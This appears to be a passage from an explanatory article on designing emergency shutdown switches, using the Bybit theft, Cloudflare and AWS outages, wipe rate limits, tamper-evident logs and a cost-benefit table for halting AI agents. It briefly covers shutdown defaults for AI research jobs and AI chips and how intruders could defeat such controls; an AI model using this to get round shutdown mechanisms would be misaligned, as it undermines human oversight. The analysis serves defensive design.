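Requiring several people to approve each transfer gave the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit little more protection than requiring one. In February 2025 thieves stole $1.46 billion from a wallet with this safeguard. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that the attackers had altered the web page the approvers used, so they all saw a legitimate transfer. Each approver also had a separate hardware device but signed without checking the full details on it.

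For the full benefit, the two key holders should use different devices and accounts, and each should check the command on a screen that the shared console does not control. They should also work in different places and, if possible, for different managers, because a manager in charge of both could order them to agree and so effectively control both keys.

### Limits on reach

A limit on how many devices one command can affect can work without anyone recognising an intruder. Omnissa sells a device-management service that competes with Intune, and its *Wipe Protection* (2026) gives the example of a company that allows ten erasures in 20 minutes. If administrators exceed that number, the service holds further erase commands until someone reviews them. An intruder who stayed within the limit would need about 111 days to erase 80,000 devices, roughly the number reported at Stryker, and staff would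 probably notice long before then.

VMware, which previously sold the same product, advised customers to set a separate limit for each type of command. The limit can be high for status requests but should be low for commands that erase devices.

The limit interferes with legitimate bulk work. A school that erases 500 tablets every summer has to approve the held commands or raise the limit. An intruder who controls an administrator account with enough authority could do the same, unless changing the limit also requires a second person. A limit is also unsuitable for a switch meant to stop everything at once.

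Automatic safety mechanisms need limits too. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a service that spreads traffic across many servers and withdraws any that fail a health check. During an outage on 20 October 2025, the checks began to fail on healthy servers, and the service withdrew capacity that customers needed. Engineers restored that capacity by switching off the automatic withdrawals. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says the company is adding a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity the checks can remove. The limit will also leave some servers in service for longer when they really are faulty.

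### Staged updates

Releasing a change to a few machines first limits the damage if it is faulty. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, already did this for new software but not for settings changes, which reached its whole network within seconds. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare had a major outage after its systems loaded a faulty settings file. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) quotes the company's plans, which include "enabling more global kill switches for features".

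Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, one of Cloudflare's existing kill switches caused another outage when engineers used it to turn off an internal testing tool. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and it exposed an error that had been in the code for years. The command went to the whole network at once. According to Cloudflare (2025), the failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28 per cent of its web traffic.

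Staged release takes longer, which matters when a company needs to block an attack quickly. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. By spring 2026 the company was releasing most settings changes in stages, with automatic checks that reverse bad ones. For some services, non-paying customers get the changes first, so they bear more of the risk.

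Cloudflare says its system would now catch the November fault after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, but it is the company's own assessment. An emergency stop often cannot wait for a staged release, so engineers need to test it beforehand on every type of system it may have to stop.

### Separate credentials and emergency access

If an administrator reads email and erases laptops from the same account, an intruder who tricks the administrator once can do both. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to give administrators privileges only for a limited time and to have them use separate, better-protected computers for the most powerful accounts. An intruder who steals an ordinary login then cannot erase anything, and a stolen administrator login may work for only a short time.

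Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* treats CISA's similar advice as a baseline and recommends that companies protect the management service as strictly as the systems that control everyone's logins. This seems right for any service that can erase every laptop in a company.

Strict access controls can also keep out the people who need to repair a system. In both outages, Cloudflare's security systems prevented staff from reaching the tools they needed. In the November outage, some customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had also failed.

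Cloudflare has since created backup ways to log in to 18 important services and extended emergency access beyond the few people who had it. These changes speed up repairs but give intruders more accounts to target. Microsoft recommends a documented emergency procedure with a review after each use, which would expose improper use but not prevent it.

### Tamper-evident logs

A log of who used a switch, when and why helps investigators only if an intruder cannot rewrite it undetected. In a common design, each entry includes a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the owner needs to keep copies of recent codes somewhere else.

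NIST's catalogue also includes a rule, reproduced in Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION*, that two people must approve the deletion or movement of selected records. Neither method stops the first harmful command, and someone has to read the log. Omnissa's service emails administrators when erasures pass the limit, so they don't have to find the problem by chance.

### Rehearsed recovery and independent review

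Rehearsals reveal missing steps before an emergency. During the October outage, AWS repaired the original fault by 2:25 a.m., but the system that manages its physical servers then became overloaded. Engineers had no established procedure for restoring it and needed about three hours to do so. Customers could not start new virtual machines normally until 1:50 p.m. AWS is now building tests of that recovery process.

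Cloudflare held a drill for more than 200 people in April 2026 to practise its emergency access. Such drills take staff time, and a live test of a shutdown switch may interrupt the service it protects, but the owner doesn't know whether a switch works until someone has pressed it.

Independent reviewers can question assumptions that the people who built a mechanism no longer notice. After the failures of Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress required public companies to obtain independent audits of their internal controls. But outside review can also fail. Both companies already had an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, whose work Pedersen describes as poor. A reviewer also learns where the switch is weak, so the owner has to protect the findings and control the reviewer's access.

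### When lost contact should halt a system

Any system with a remote safety mechanism will sometimes lose contact with it. Anyone who can cut the connection can halt the system if it is designed to stop when contact is lost, or prevent a halt if it is designed to keep running.

Stopping is the better default for a system that could do serious, lasting harm without supervision and is safe once stopped, such as many chemical processes and OpenAI's frontier research jobs. If people depend on the system from minute to minute, as with a ventilator or an aircraft's flight controls, it is better to keep it running by default. The choice also depends on how reliable the connection is, as with the keep-alive signals proposed for AI chips.

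There are also intermediate choices. Cloudflare's systems now try to continue with the last settings that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If they cannot, each product either lets traffic through or blocks it, whichever does less harm. The bot detector lets traffic through, because a website can tolerate some unwanted bots better than going offline. A check on administrators' passwords should normally block traffic instead. A system can also run for a fixed period without contact and then shut down in an orderly way, which gives staff time to repair a cable.

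Engineers need to plan for subsystems that return invalid data as well as those that stop responding. AWS had designed its customer support site to keep working if a subsystem that supplies account information failed to respond. During the October outage, the subsystem returned invalid information instead, and the site locked out legitimate users.

### Whether the switch is worth having

A simple test is to compare the harm a mechanism should prevent in an average year with the harm expected from its abuse and errors. The expected harm from each kind of event is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do.

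The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs AI agents for other businesses and has a 10 per cent chance each year of a serious incident, in which a working shutdown switch would prevent $15 million of damage. An intruder who abused the switch would cause $50 million of damage by halting every customer's agents at a bad moment. Needless halts happen once every five years and cost $1 million each. The holders have the same chances of being compromised or out of reach as before, but the chance of compromise is now per year.

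With one holder, the switch works 95 per cent of the time, so it averts 0.10 × 0.95 × $15 million, or $1,425,000 a year. Abuse costs 0.01 × $50 million, or $500,000, and needless halts cost $200,000. The net benefit is $725,000. The table gives the results for other arrangements in thousands of dollars a year:

| Who must agree | Harm averted | Harm from abuse | Harm from needless halts | Net benefit |
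|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1,425 | 500 | 200 | 725 |
| Two of three | 1,489 | 15 | 200 | 1,274 |
| Three of three | 1,286 | under 1 | 200 | 1,086 |
| Two of three, through one weak console | 1,489 | 515 | 200 | 774 |

Requiring all three holders to act almost eliminates abuse, but it is less useful overall than requiring any two of the three, because the switch fails more often in an emergency. The weak console removes most of the benefit of adding holders.

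The result also depends on how often emergencies happen. With one holder, the switch does more harm than good if the company expects serious incidents less often than about once every 20 years. A switch that needs two of three holders is worth having even if incidents happen only once every 60 years.

The chance of abuse is the hardest number to estimate, because intruders may target the switch for the damage it can do. The company can instead work out how high that chance would have to be to change the decision. In this example, the two-of-three switch is worth having until the yearly chance of abuse reaches about 2.6 per cent. The company should also count its customers' losses, since most of the $50 million would fall on them. If it counted only its own, it would spend too little on protecting the switch.
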